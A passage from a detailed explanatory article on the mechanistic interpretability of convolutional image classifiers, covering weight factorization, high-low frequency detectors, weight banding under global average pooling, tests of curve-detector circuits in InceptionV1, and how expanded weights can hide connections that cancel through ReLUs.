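The connection from conv2d2 to these detectors passes through a bottleneck, which the team warns may partly explain why the factors are so clear. Szegedy and colleagues report that a 1×1 convolution reduces 192 channels to 96 before the 3×3 convolution produces 128 outputs. Multiplying the weights of these two convolutions gives the expanded weights, much as multiplying a spatial factor by a channel factor gives SC.

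The width of the bottleneck cannot explain why two factors are enough. After the max-pooling that follows conv2d2, six detectors with a 3×3 window give a matrix of 54 rows. Its rank cannot exceed 54, so a bottleneck of 96 channels imposes no tighter limit. Even for all fifteen detectors, which give 135 rows, the bottleneck would allow a rank of 96. Training with fewer channels may still have led the network to learn bottleneck channels that add up many high-frequency or low-frequency inputs, and the factorization may have recovered those sums.

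To answer the concern, the team looked at other networks and found individual high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. These were 29% to 33% of the way through each network, close to the 33% in InceptionV1. The team also found candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes. It then factored the weights leading to such detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each network again had one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor, with nearly symmetric spatial maps.

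*High-Low Frequency Detectors* notes that similar factors appear in models without this bottleneck, which is good evidence that the bottleneck is not necessary. The factors' symmetry is less informative, since a single contrast in any network would produce two opposite factors. The comparison shows that other networks build the same contrast from the same two kinds of texture.

A related division may exist in animals. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes neurons whose receptive field, the region of the image that affects them, has two parts. One part responds to a high-frequency texture even when the texture shifts, and the other responds to a low-frequency pattern in a fixed position. The match is partial because the LF-factor responds to low frequency in general, while each mouse neuron responds to a fixed low-frequency pattern.

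### What factoring makes harder

*Visualizing Weights* lists three drawbacks of factorization. One is that a single factor can mix several meanings. The method groups inputs by the shape of their kernel maps, and inputs that detect different things may have the same map. In mixed3b, for example, high-low frequency detectors facing in either direction excite the neurons that detect object boundaries. Applying the basic method to one of these neurons puts the high-to-low and low-to-high detectors in the same factor.

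The fit cannot separate two opposite detectors when their weights are the same. For example, if each has weights of (0, 1, 0) across a window of three cells, their columns in M are identical, and one factor with a loading of 1 for each reproduces both exactly. Adding a second factor would not improve the fit. Feature visualization of the combined factor would then optimize one image for two detectors that respond most strongly to opposite arrangements of the same textures.

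A factor also cannot be treated as a single neuron with its own weights and threshold when tracing a circuit further back, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons each have a loading of 1 in a factor, and their inputs before the ReLU are 3 and −2. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, so the factor has a value of 3. Adding the inputs first and then applying a ReLU would give 1. Finding out what activates the factor therefore requires going back to the separate neurons.

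Factoring each later neuron's weights separately makes the network as a whole harder to follow, because each neuron gets its own set of groups, or basis. Two factors for each of the 480 neurons in mixed3b would give 960 groups, almost four times the 256 mixed3a channels they summarize. It would also be hard to see when two neurons use the same input, because that input would appear in a different mixture each time. Voss and colleagues suggest converting the components back to neurons to connect the results. Families of neurons that share factors, such as the high-low frequency detectors, avoid some of this problem, but only within the family.

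A factorization with few factors mostly describes the large weights, because missing a weight of 3 entirely adds nine times as much squared error as missing a weight of 1. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about how language models work, reports that helpful and harmful weights occur at all magnitudes in a trained transformer. It is unclear whether InceptionV1 has a similar mixture. If it does, a factorization could reproduce most of the variance and still leave out weights that the network depends on.

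Researchers still use semi-NMF, though mostly on activations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that semi-NMF found features comparable to those of sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite a layer's activations using a larger set of learned directions. Those comparisons were small, and few researchers have tested the two methods systematically at large scale.

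## What did factored weights show about a whole layer?

The high-low frequency factors describe a few related neurons, but the circuits team also used one-sided NMF to look at many neurons in a layer at once, without first working out what any of them detects. The resulting visualizations showed horizontal stripes in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, so uniform that the researchers first thought they were a bug.

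### Three factors as red, green and blue

For each neuron separately, one-sided NMF reduces the input channels to three factors, whose values at each position set the amounts of red, green and blue in that cell. A neuron with a 5×5 window becomes a tiny color picture made from 75 numbers, much like a first-layer filter. Each color represents a group of input channels that the factorization put together, rather than a color of light as in a first-layer filter. A yellow cell, for example, is one where the red and green groups both have large weights.

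*Visualizing Weights* recommends the display as an easy first step, because people often don't adopt interpretability methods that are hard to use. Its ordinary example shows ten neurons from the 5×5 branch of mixed4d, a layer in the middle of the network. Their pictures have clear spatial structure, whereas the random weights of an untrained network would look like colored noise. The display is therefore a quick check that the neurons have learned something.

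The factored weights do not show what the neurons have learned. A neuron that responds to car windows above wheels might appear as red above blue, and so might one that responds to sky above grass. Colors are also hard to compare between neurons because the order of the three factors is arbitrary. The team used a heuristic to assign the colors consistently, but red in two pictures may still stand for different input channels.

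Another difficulty is that the spatial factors can be negative, and a screen can't show a negative amount of a color. Whoever makes the display has to shift, clip or recode the values, which makes it a poor guide to which weights excite and which inhibit. The display also doesn't show how much of the weights the three factors miss.

*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) also separates convolutional weights into a spatial part and a channel part. It reports that networks trained on different datasets and tasks have similar spatial filters and, to a lesser extent, similar channel weights. Showing only the spatial part may therefore make two networks look more alike than they are.

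### Stripes in the last layer

*Visualizing Weights* shows eight neurons from mixed5b, the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, and all eight have horizontal stripes. Ludwig Schubert, a member of the team, found the pattern by accident. Petrov, Voss and colleagues named it and investigated when it occurs in *Weight Banding* (2021). They compare the layer to muscle under a microscope, which has regular striations that distinguish it from other tissue. The pattern is striking because so many neurons share it. No individual weight in the layer is unusual, and a single striped neuron might just detect something with a distinct top and bottom.

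A stripe means that the weights change from row to row but hardly at all along a row, so the neuron's weight from input channel i, W[x, y, i], is close to a value w[y, i] that does not depend on x. Substituting this into the convolution gives

z(p) ≈ c + Σ w[y, i] · (Σ a(p + (x, y), i))

where the inner sum runs over x and the outer one over y and i. The neuron adds up each input channel along each row of its window and then weights the totals. Its input depends on what is above what, but not on what is to the left of what. Real stripes are less regular, and some neurons have extra weight in the center of the middle stripe.

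The bottleneck does not affect this interpretation. Its 1×1 convolution mixes channels at a single position, so if the 5×5 weights are constant along a row, the expanded weights are too.

Petrov and colleagues found the same stripes in the last convolutional layers of the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. They sorted the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their factored weights to make groups easier to see. The stripes lie inside each neuron's picture, so the sorting can't have created them.

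### What averaging removes

Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes were related to how a network passes its last grids of activations to the classifier. InceptionV1 uses global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with its average. For a 7×7 grid,

g(i) = (1/49) Σ a(p, i)

with the sum running over all 49 positions. A fully connected layer, which has a weight from every input to every output, then computes the category scores from these averages. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this operation as a replacement for the larger fully connected layers that classifiers used until then. It lists as an advantage that averaging "sums out the spatial information", which makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears.

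Averaging also discards the arrangement of an object's parts, unless an earlier neuron has responded to that arrangement. Petrov and colleagues hypothesize that banding is a learned way of preserving spatial information that pooling would otherwise remove.

An invented grid with three rows and one column shows how this could work. In a landscape photograph, a blue detector fires in the top row and a green detector fires in the bottom row, both at strength 1. Turning the photograph upside down swaps their positions. A later neuron has weights of 1 from the blue detector one row above it and the green detector one row below it, and a bias of −1. In the upright photograph, its input in the middle row is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In the other rows, and in every row of the upside-down photograph, its input is zero or less.

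| Average over the grid | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Blue detector | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green detector | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Later neuron | 1/3 | 0 |

Only the third average differs between the photographs, because the later neuron has turned a spatial difference into a difference in how much one channel fires, which averaging preserves.

AlexNet has no global average pooling, so its fully connected layer can treat each position differently, and the weights of that layer vary strongly with vertical position. This fits the hypothesis, since AlexNet seems to use information about vertical position without needing stripes to preserve it.

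In their standard designs, AlexNet and VGG19 both end with max-pooling over small windows, followed by fully connected layers that still receive a grid of positions. Global average pooling therefore cannot explain why only one of them would have stripes. The four networks also differ in many other ways, so stronger evidence requires changing one thing at a time.

### Experiments on a simplified network

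Petrov and colleagues built a simpler network for this purpose. It has six groups of convolutions with L2 pooling between them. L2 pooling combines neighboring activations by squaring them, adding or averaging the squares, and taking the square root. Global average pooling then reduces the last grids to 512 values, and a fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 outputs. They trained the network for 90 epochs, or passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The last convolutional layer, 5b, reliably had stripes, and the two layers before it usually did.

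In one experiment, rotating the training images by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical. A programming or numerical error would presumably have left them horizontal, so their direction must come from the photographs, where up and down differ more consistently than left and right.

The rotation also helps rule out an effect of padding, the zeros that a network adds around a grid so that windows at the border have enough values. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged all the kernels in each layer of several networks. The mean kernels were mostly symmetric about their centers, but ResNet-18 had some lopsided ones in layers where the convolution moves two positions at a time. With the usual image size, these convolutions meet the padding only at the top and left. Training on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224 reduced the same kind of lopsidedness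 in ResNet-50.

Padding can therefore affect an entire layer. But padding stays in the same place when the photographs are rotated, while Petrov and colleagues' stripes rotated with them. The mean kernels are not enough to confirm or rule out banding, because averaging a neuron that has a positive upper stripe with one that has a negative upper stripe can cancel both.

In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues removed global average pooling, so that the fully connected layer received all 49 positions separately, and the stripes disappeared. The change also multiplied that layer's weights by 49, from 512 × 1,001 = 512,512 to about 25.1 million, and the network overfit, fitting the training images at the expense of new ones. They call the result "pretty strong evidence" that aggressive pooling causes banding. But the experiment doesn't show whether the stripes disappeared because the classifier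 had information about position or because the network trained differently with so many more weights.

A third version averaged each row of the last grids but kept the seven rows separate. The classifier could then use vertical position directly, with only seven times as many weights, about 3.6 million. If banding exists to preserve vertical information through the final average, it should have disappeared. The stripes seemed to vanish from 5b, but clear ones remained in 5a, the layer before, and resembled those in the original network's 5b.

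This result surprised Petrov and colleagues, and the simplest form of their hypothesis does not predict it. Layer 5a may preserve vertical information for some other reason, or the stripes may have more than one cause. Checking only the last layer would have been misleading, because the stripes appeared to be gone there. Several other changes to the network left the stripes in place.

### Retraining three standard networks

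To test whether the results depended on the simplified design, the team trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch, once with rotated images and once without the pooling before the fully connected layers. The table compares their last convolutional layers with that of the simplified network.

| Network | Original setup | Images rotated by 90 degrees | Final pooling removed |
|---|---|---|---|
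| Simplified network | Horizontal stripes | Vertical stripes | No stripes |
| InceptionV1 | Horizontal stripes | Vertical stripes | No stripes |
| ResNet50 | Horizontal stripes | Vertical stripes | No stripes |
| VGG19 | Horizontal stripes | Vertical stripes | Horizontal stripes |

Rotation had the expected effect on every network, which is good evidence that banding depends on the vertical structure of the photographs. Removing the final pooling had the expected effect on every network except VGG19, whose weights looked much the same. Final pooling therefore matters in some networks, but banding can occur without it. VGG19's several earlier pooling operations could explain its banding, but extending the hypothesis to include them would make it harder to refute, since almost every convolutional classifier has pooling somewhere.

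### Do the stripes preserve useful information?

These experiments changed the data or the design and looked at the resulting weights, but none measured whether the classifier uses what the stripes encode. Later studies have come closer, although none appears to have tested the hypothesis directly.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found that common networks hold a surprising amount of information about where in the image something is. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether such information survives global average pooling. They placed a small photograph at one of several locations on a black canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to report the location. The network ended in global average pooling, with one channel per location, and was 100% accurate on grids of up to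 7×7 locations. Another version, which shuffled the channels at random between the pooling and a final linear layer, was only 21.4% accurate on the 7×7 grid with zero padding, so the position information lay in which channels fired.

These networks had learned to report locations, so they show only what is possible. A further test used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and kept its weights fixed. Islam and colleagues added a 1×1 convolution to its last grids, averaged the result, and trained only the new weights V to report the location k. The order of these two steps makes no difference, since

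(1/n) Σ (Σ V[k, i] · a(p, i)) = Σ V[k, i] · g(i)

where n is the number of positions, the outer sum on the left runs over positions and the other sums run over channels. The same weights would therefore give the same answer from the averages alone. They could recover the location, so an ordinary image classifier does carry some spatial information through its final average.

This supports the premise of the banding hypothesis but not its claim about what the stripes do. Islam and colleagues examined activations rather than the shapes of the weights, and they studied the absolute position of one object, whereas banded weights respond to the vertical order of features inside a window.

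Another of their experiments did show that a network relies on position channels, but that network labels every pixel of a street scene. Removing the 500 channels that changed most when an image was mirrored lowered the network's score for overlap with the correct labels from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Mirroring changes horizontal position, which mostly doesn't affect banded neurons.

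A uniform last layer might also be a sign that its neurons have learned very little. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared more than 524 million 3×3 kernels from 391 networks. The kernels in the last tenth of a network's depth differed most from the rest. Some layers contained only a few patterns, perhaps because the network was too large for its dataset. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) describes this in the last layer of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and connects the lack of variety with overfitting.

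Overfitting is an unlikely cause of banding, because the version of the simplified network without final pooling overfit but had no stripes. The rotation experiment is less decisive on this question, because a neuron that had learned little else might still pick up the average difference between the top and bottom of photographs, and its stripes would also turn with the images.

Replacing each weight in a banded layer with the average of its column could distinguish these explanations, because it removes the vertical order but keeps each input channel's total weight. If the stripes carry useful information, this should reduce accuracy more than a similar change along the rows.

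Banding may not be the best way for a network to track vertical position, even if it does carry that information. Petrov and colleagues suggest that if spatial information could reach the classifier more efficiently, the channels might be free to encode relationships between features instead. They do not recommend any change to network design.

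## How was a reading of the weights tested?

Petrov and colleagues tested their explanation of the stripes by changing the network and retraining it, but the readings of individual neurons needed other tests. A kernel map with positive weights along an arc may not explain why the later neuron detects curves. A mixed3b neuron has 255 other inputs, and the one in the map may have little effect on its response to photographs. The earlier neuron may rarely fire, its label may be wrong, or the many small weights outside the diagram may together account for most of the later neuron's activation.

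The circuits team measured how the curve detectors behave, rebuilt the detectors' circuit by hand, and trained a network with rotational symmetry to see whether the same features would form. *Zoom In* also proposed editing weights and checking whether the network changes as the reading predicts.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Behavioral tests check whether neurons labeled as curve detectors respond to curves. If they did not, there would be no point in explaining how their weights detect curves. But passing such a test does not confirm the explanation, because very different weights could produce the same responses.

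The team split the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

- Curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves.
- The neurons respond to many kinds of curve.
- They have no unrelated second function.
- The family as a whole covers every orientation.

The team checked the orientations by rotating photographs that activated one of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each detector's activation formed a rough bell curve around its preferred angle, and as one detector stopped firing, another started. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The preferred angles are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors in the gaps by applying sparse autoencoders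 to the early layers.

Rotating a photograph of a curve also rotates everything else in it, so the team's drawn curves were a cleaner test. The best drawings raised a detector's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference. As expected, tight curves activated a detector over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, because a tight curve turns through more directions.

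The detectors also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, so they might detect any shape pointing in the right direction. The team tested this with drawings of two straight lines meeting at a corner. A detector responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. The strongest response increased each time the team made the corner rounder. Both results fit the interpretation of the kernel maps as a search for tangents, since a straight line can match only part of the band of positive weights.

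Another result fits the inhibitory weights. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves of the opposite orientation, a response that the team called an echo. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. Suppose an early detector fires at strength 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and a later detector has a weight of 1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposite one. With no bias or other inputs, the later detector behaves as follows:

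| Curve in the image | Input from the matching detector | Input from the opposite detector | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Opposite | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |

Without the inhibition, the later detector would output 0.2 for the opposite curve and so have the echo too. The real neurons have many more inputs, so their inhibition may not be the only reason the echo disappears.

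The drawings also showed that tiny changes in orientation or curvature, some barely visible, could change a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The simple reading of the kernel maps predicts a smooth response, so it does not account for this. The description "responds to curves in this orientation" is more reliable across a range of images than for any particular one. The cause may lie in earlier layers, because the team saw the same fragility in the edge detectors of conv2d1, the network's second layer. The team expected changes to individual pixels to include worse cases, since they offer far more ways to alter an image than orientation and curvature do.

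Drawn shapes can also suggest the wrong label. Neuron mixed4a 406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. But photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so the team concluded that it is better described as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions.

### What makes neuron 379 fire on photographs?

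The team studied one curve detector, mixed3b 379, in more detail. Across ImageNet, its input before the ReLU averages about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. The team sampled image patches at different levels of this input:

| Input before the ReLU | What the patches usually show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the neuron's feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly off in orientation or otherwise imperfect |
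| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The last row supports the reading of the negative weights, because the neuron's input is lower for curves in other orientations than for patches without a curve. If those curves merely failed to excite the neuron, its input would be about the same in both cases.

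People looking at samples this way can easily see what they expect, so Cammarata labeled more than 800 patches without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees off. Because strong activations are rare, the team drew a fixed number of patches from each 100-unit range of activation. The labels separated clearly by activation, with curves at the high end.

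Many patches that activated the neuron had neither of the two curve labels. To find out why, the team calculated each mixed3a neuron's contribution and optimized an image for the resulting combination of neurons. These images often showed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed, and the team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding them. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he had begun to see afterimages, and he could not tell whether some faint curves were real.

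These pictures are weaker evidence than the labels. Much of neuron 379's input comes from early curve detectors, so an image optimized for its inputs would probably contain a curve even if those detectors had fired when no curve was present. The calculation shows which earlier neurons made neuron 379 fire, but not whether they were responding to a real curve.

The strongest activations are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each activation occurs. Most of the patches labeled as curves barely activate the neuron, because such weak activations are so much more common. If 1% of a million weakly activating patches were mislabeled as curves, that would add 10,000 false curves, far more than a few hundred real ones that activate the neuron strongly. For this reason, the team did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

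It instead measured how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output:

contribution to the average = a · P(a)

where P(a) is the probability of activation a. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 patches, at strength 10 on 95 of them and at strength 200 on the other five. The five strong cases make up 5% of the firings but supply 1,000 of the 1,950 units of activation, or 51%.

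By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's activation. The team considered this consistent with a curve detector and attributed the rest to labeling errors or to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may be right, but 45% is a lot to explain this way, and one person did all the labeling. The evidence that the neuron detects curves is firmest for strong activations. Weak activations could still have an unrelated cause, although the team found no sign of a second function.

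The team expected to study the ten neurons in a week, but the work took months. The team believed that a feature visualization and some photographs were usually enough to understand a family's main function, and that few neurons would need the full set of tests.

### A curve detector written by hand

*Curve Circuits* used its reading of the weights to build a new network that detects curves. According to Olah's slides, the network has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program fills in the weights. Rohin Shah, summarizing the work in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the original network. This matters because copying InceptionV1's weights would reproduce its behavior even if no one understood them.

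Shah describes an algorithm in which Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, combine into rough line detectors. These combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which then combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from the simpler shapes along the tangent of the shape it detects. Because each kind of neuron comes in rotated copies, Shah estimates that there is about 50 times less to understand.

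An invented rule shows how a program could write one of these steps. For an early curve detector whose curve bulges in direction φ, set the weight at each cell on the large curve to

W[x, y] = cos(φ − n(x, y))

and at every other cell to zero. Here n(x, y) is the direction in which the large curve bulges at that cell. The following table applies the rule to three cells of a large curve that bulges upward, with angles measured clockwise from straight up.

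| Early curve bulges toward | Left end, n = −30° | Top, n = 0° | Right end, n = 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, same orientation | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 20°, slightly to the right | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 180°, opposite orientation | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 |

The rule gives positive weights along the curve for the same orientation and negative weights for the opposite orientation. For a slightly rotated detector, it also makes the weights stronger at the end of the curve where that detector matches better, as in many of InceptionV1's kernel maps. With ten detectors in each layer, this one-line rule would set 2,500 weights. If such a short rule produces a working detector, the regularities visible in the maps can perform the function inferred from them.

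The team compared the two networks by measuring their responses to drawn curves. The handwritten neurons' responses approximated those of the natural neurons over a range of radii and orientations.

The comparison tests several readings together. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) was asked how to trust the pictures that label neurons, and answered that one can trace each neuron back through earlier ones to the image. Building the handwritten network requires doing this in practice. A serious mistake about how edges form lines, for example, would probably spoil the later curve detectors, however convincing their own kernel maps looked.

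In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah considered writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". Philosophers of science call this kind of model building "recomposition", in which scientists divide a system into parts, work out what each does, and assemble a model from what they have learned. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats the curve circuit as an example.

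A successful reconstruction shows that an algorithm is sufficient to produce a behavior, but not that the original system uses only that algorithm. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 2 from an early curve detector, and another has a weight of 1 from the same detector and 1 from a line detector. On drawings that make both detectors fire equally, the two neurons give identical outputs. If someone disables the early curve detector, the first neuron stops firing, while the second keeps half its input.

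The case for the curve circuit is stronger than this example suggests, because the pattern that the team wrote into the new network is visible in InceptionV1's original weights. The pattern can detect curves, but it is unclear how much of InceptionV1's own response depends on it. Pruning experiments like those of Hamblin and colleagues address this more directly.

Shah notes that the handwritten network is not robust to colors and textures, whereas InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to curves in many colors and textures. The original network must therefore do something that the handwritten one doesn't. Part of the difference may be that shape neurons gradually incorporate more sophisticated texture neurons, which Cammarata studied according to the contribution notes for *Curve Circuits*. Some of the smaller weights that the team could not interpret may also contribute. Drawn curves are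 a good test of the shape algorithm, but they are easier than real photographs, whose variety the handwritten network cannot handle.

### A network with symmetry built in

The team also expected that if rotation is as important to the early layers as the kernel maps suggest, a network designed around rotation would learn similar families of neurons. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues trained such a network on ImageNet, basing its design loosely on InceptionV1.

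Half of the network's neurons must come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half must respond the same way at every rotation. The network enforces this by sharing weights between pairs of neurons that have the same relation to each other, just as an ordinary convolution shares them between positions.

The new network's mixed3b layer learned counterparts to several of InceptionV1's families:

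- curve detectors;
- boundary detectors, which use several cues to find the edges of objects;
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out;
- detectors of fur that parts in a particular direction.

Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction. The features the network learned to copy are informative because its sets of 16 could have held other patterns. The existence of rotated copies is not evidence, because the design guarantees them.

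The result is fairly loose evidence. The article shows the matching families side by side but does not measure how similar they are. It also does not compare the weights that build the new curve detectors with those in InceptionV1, so the result is stronger evidence about which features form than about how the network computes them. Many networks trained on photographs learn curve detectors, so this one might have learned them even if the team had misread InceptionV1's weights.

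Olah and colleagues did not try to tune the network, and they describe its accuracy on test images as "abysmal". The families formed anyway, which suggests that they do not depend on the network becoming a good classifier. But it is unclear whether a well-tuned network of this kind would keep the same families, and the experiment gives no evidence that built-in symmetry improves accuracy.

Later evidence about the connections comes from a vision transformer, a type of image model not built mainly from convolutions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the inputs of a feature that detects the upper half of curves. Line detectors combine to form a simple curve detector, which then combines with other line detectors to form this more complex feature. The paper describes the circuit as similar to those in InceptionV1. The similarity is in the order in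 which features combine, not in the spatial pattern of the weights, because a vision transformer has no 5×5 kernel maps to compare.

### Editing the weights

*Zoom In* argues that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. Zimmermann and colleagues take a similar view of causal understanding in their occlusion study, but they changed the image instead of the network.

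For the neuron whose weights one edits, part of the prediction is only arithmetic. If an edit changes the weights by ΔW and leaves the earlier layers alone, the neuron's input changes by

Δz(p, j) = Σ ΔW[x, y, i, j] · a(p + (x, y), i)

For a direct convolution, this formula holds however the neurons are interpreted, so testing a reading of the weights requires a prediction about images or later behavior. For example, if negative weights from the opposite curve detectors make a neuron selective, removing them should make it respond to opposite curves again and have little effect on its response to straight lines. Someone who had mislabeled the earlier neurons would make the wrong prediction.

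*Zoom In* promised a later article that would test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights, but the Distill series contains no such article. Olah's 2020 slides report one edit, in which the team removed the detector for a right-facing head with a neck, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. This is the result expected from the reading of the weights, and it shows that the neuron affects the final classification.

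The slides include no error rates and no results for left-facing animals. Removing any useful neuron might cause mistakes, so the mistakes are evidence for a specifically right-facing pathway only if left-facing animals are less affected. Removing a whole neuron also does not test how its weights are arranged. Mirroring the kernel map from the head detector would test that reading more directly, since the edited neuron should then prefer a head on the wrong side of the neck.

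Bottlenecks make such precise edits difficult because the network stores the 1×1 weights U and the 5×5 weights V, not their product. Changing the weights in U from one mixed3a neuron also alters its connections to other neurons in the branch, and changing the weights in V to one curve detector also alters that detector's connections from other inputs. In general, no edit to the stored weights can change one kernel map without changing others. One could instead calculate a connection's contribution from the expanded weights and subtract it from the later neuron's input, but the result would be approximate because the expanded weights omit the ReLU between U and V.

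The curve detectors respond more strongly when small lines run perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this combing, and it is one candidate for an edit. The team favored none of the explanations it considered. Combing might help the network recognize spoked wheels, clocks with marks around the rim, or fur, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors from edges. When the team used the detectors to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted lines, which the team thought it could probably remove by editing the circuit. If such an edit removed the lines and left the response to plain curves unchanged, curve detection would not depend on combing.

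Researchers have since edited other vision models. *EXP-CAM* (2025) cites 2024 work by Rajaram and colleagues that extracted circuits for recognizing concepts and showed that targeted edits could change a model's predictions and make it more robust. *SALVE* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features, then edits the weights of a classifier's final layer. It scales each weight, with adjustable strength, according to how much a chosen feature contributes to the activation that the weight multiplies. It also estimates the strength needed to reduce the feature's contribution to a category's score to zero, which measures how much the category depends on that feature.

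This kind of test is easiest in the final layer, because the weights there lead directly to the category scores. A curve detector in mixed3b affects those scores only through many later layers. If an edit to its weights left the classifications unchanged, the reading could still be right, because other neurons might supply the same information.

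## When does a connection look absent or simpler than it is?

The expanded weights between two neurons can be close to zero even when the earlier neuron strongly affects the later one. *Visualizing Weights* gives an example in which the later neuron is mixed3b 345, which detects vertical boundaries between objects.

Neuron 345 responds to several signs of a boundary, including edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines. It also has strong positive weights, arranged in a vertical line, from high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a, both those for fine detail on the left and those for fine detail on the right. This suits a boundary detector, since a sharp object can be on either side of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that eight of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the largest weights from the whole family help detect boundaries.

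Conv2d2 89, one layer further back, strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but its expanded weights to neuron 345 are nearly zero.

### Two directions that cancel

A small version of the circuit shows why. Let L and R be the activations of one texture detector to the left and right of a possible boundary. Two middle neurons compare them, and a later neuron adds the results:

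A = ReLU(L − R)

B = ReLU(R − L)

A + B = |L − R|

If L is larger, A equals the difference and B is zero. If R is larger, A is zero and B equals the difference. The later neuron therefore responds to a change of texture in either direction. Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs, so the expanded weight from L is the sum of the two routes, 1 × 1 through A and (−1) × 1 through B, which is 0. The expanded weight from R is also 0.

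| L | R | A | B | Later neuron | Prediction from the expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two routes still cancel if you replace the ReLU with a linear function of a different slope. With a slope of ½ instead of 1, they contribute ½(L − R) and ½(R − L), which sum to zero.

The same happens with whole kernel maps. Let U(k) be the map from a conv2d2 neuron to high-low frequency detector k, and V(k) the map from that detector to the boundary detector. The expanded weight at offset r is

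E[r] = Σ V(k)[d] · U(k)[r − d]

with the sum running over the detectors k and the offsets d. Two detectors that face in opposite directions should have nearly opposite maps from conv2d2, and neuron 345 has similar maps from both, so each detector's terms cancel the other's. The connection then has a small L2 norm as well. A reader who ranks connections by size would leave it out of the diagram and might conclude that texture does not matter to the neuron.

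*High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that removing the ReLUs is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". The circuits team justified it as a guide to what would happen if the neurons in the intermediate layer fired. In the small circuit, A and B can never fire together, so the expanded weights describe a state that cannot occur. The easiest way to avoid the error is to draw the two steps separately, with the high-low frequency detectors in between. This takes more panels, and a reader has to know which intermediate neurons to include.

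### When multiplying out helps

Expanded weights clarify the circuit behind mixed3b 208, a neuron that detects black and white at the center of its window. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all distinguish black and white from color, so a diagram of these direct connections shows several similar neurons without making clear what they do together. Voss and colleagues also drew the 18 largest expanded weights from conv2d2, sorted into two rows by a factorization. These weights show that neuron 208 detects an absence of color in the center.

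The two cases differ in the signs of the routes. On a given photograph, each ReLU either passes a change on or blocks it, so the actual effect of a small change in the earlier activation a is

∂z/∂a = Σ g(k) · w(k)

where w(k) is the product of the weights along route k, and g(k) is 1 if every neuron on the route is above zero and 0 otherwise. The expanded weight is the same sum with every g(k) set to 1. If all the products have the same sign, the actual effect lies somewhere between zero and the expanded weight. The drawing may exaggerate it but cannot get its direction wrong. If the signs differ, the effect may be positive on one photograph and negative on another, and the expanded weight may resemble neither.

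Neuron 208 probably belongs to the easier case. Color lowers the activations of the black-and-white detectors, and those detectors excite neuron 208, so the main routes from color neurons are all negative. The expanded weights can still get the size of the effect wrong. Suppose the simplified black-and-white detector, with its bias of 2 and three weights of −1, passes its output on with a weight of 1. When all three colors fire at strength 2, the expanded weights predict a drop of 6, but the real drop is only 2.

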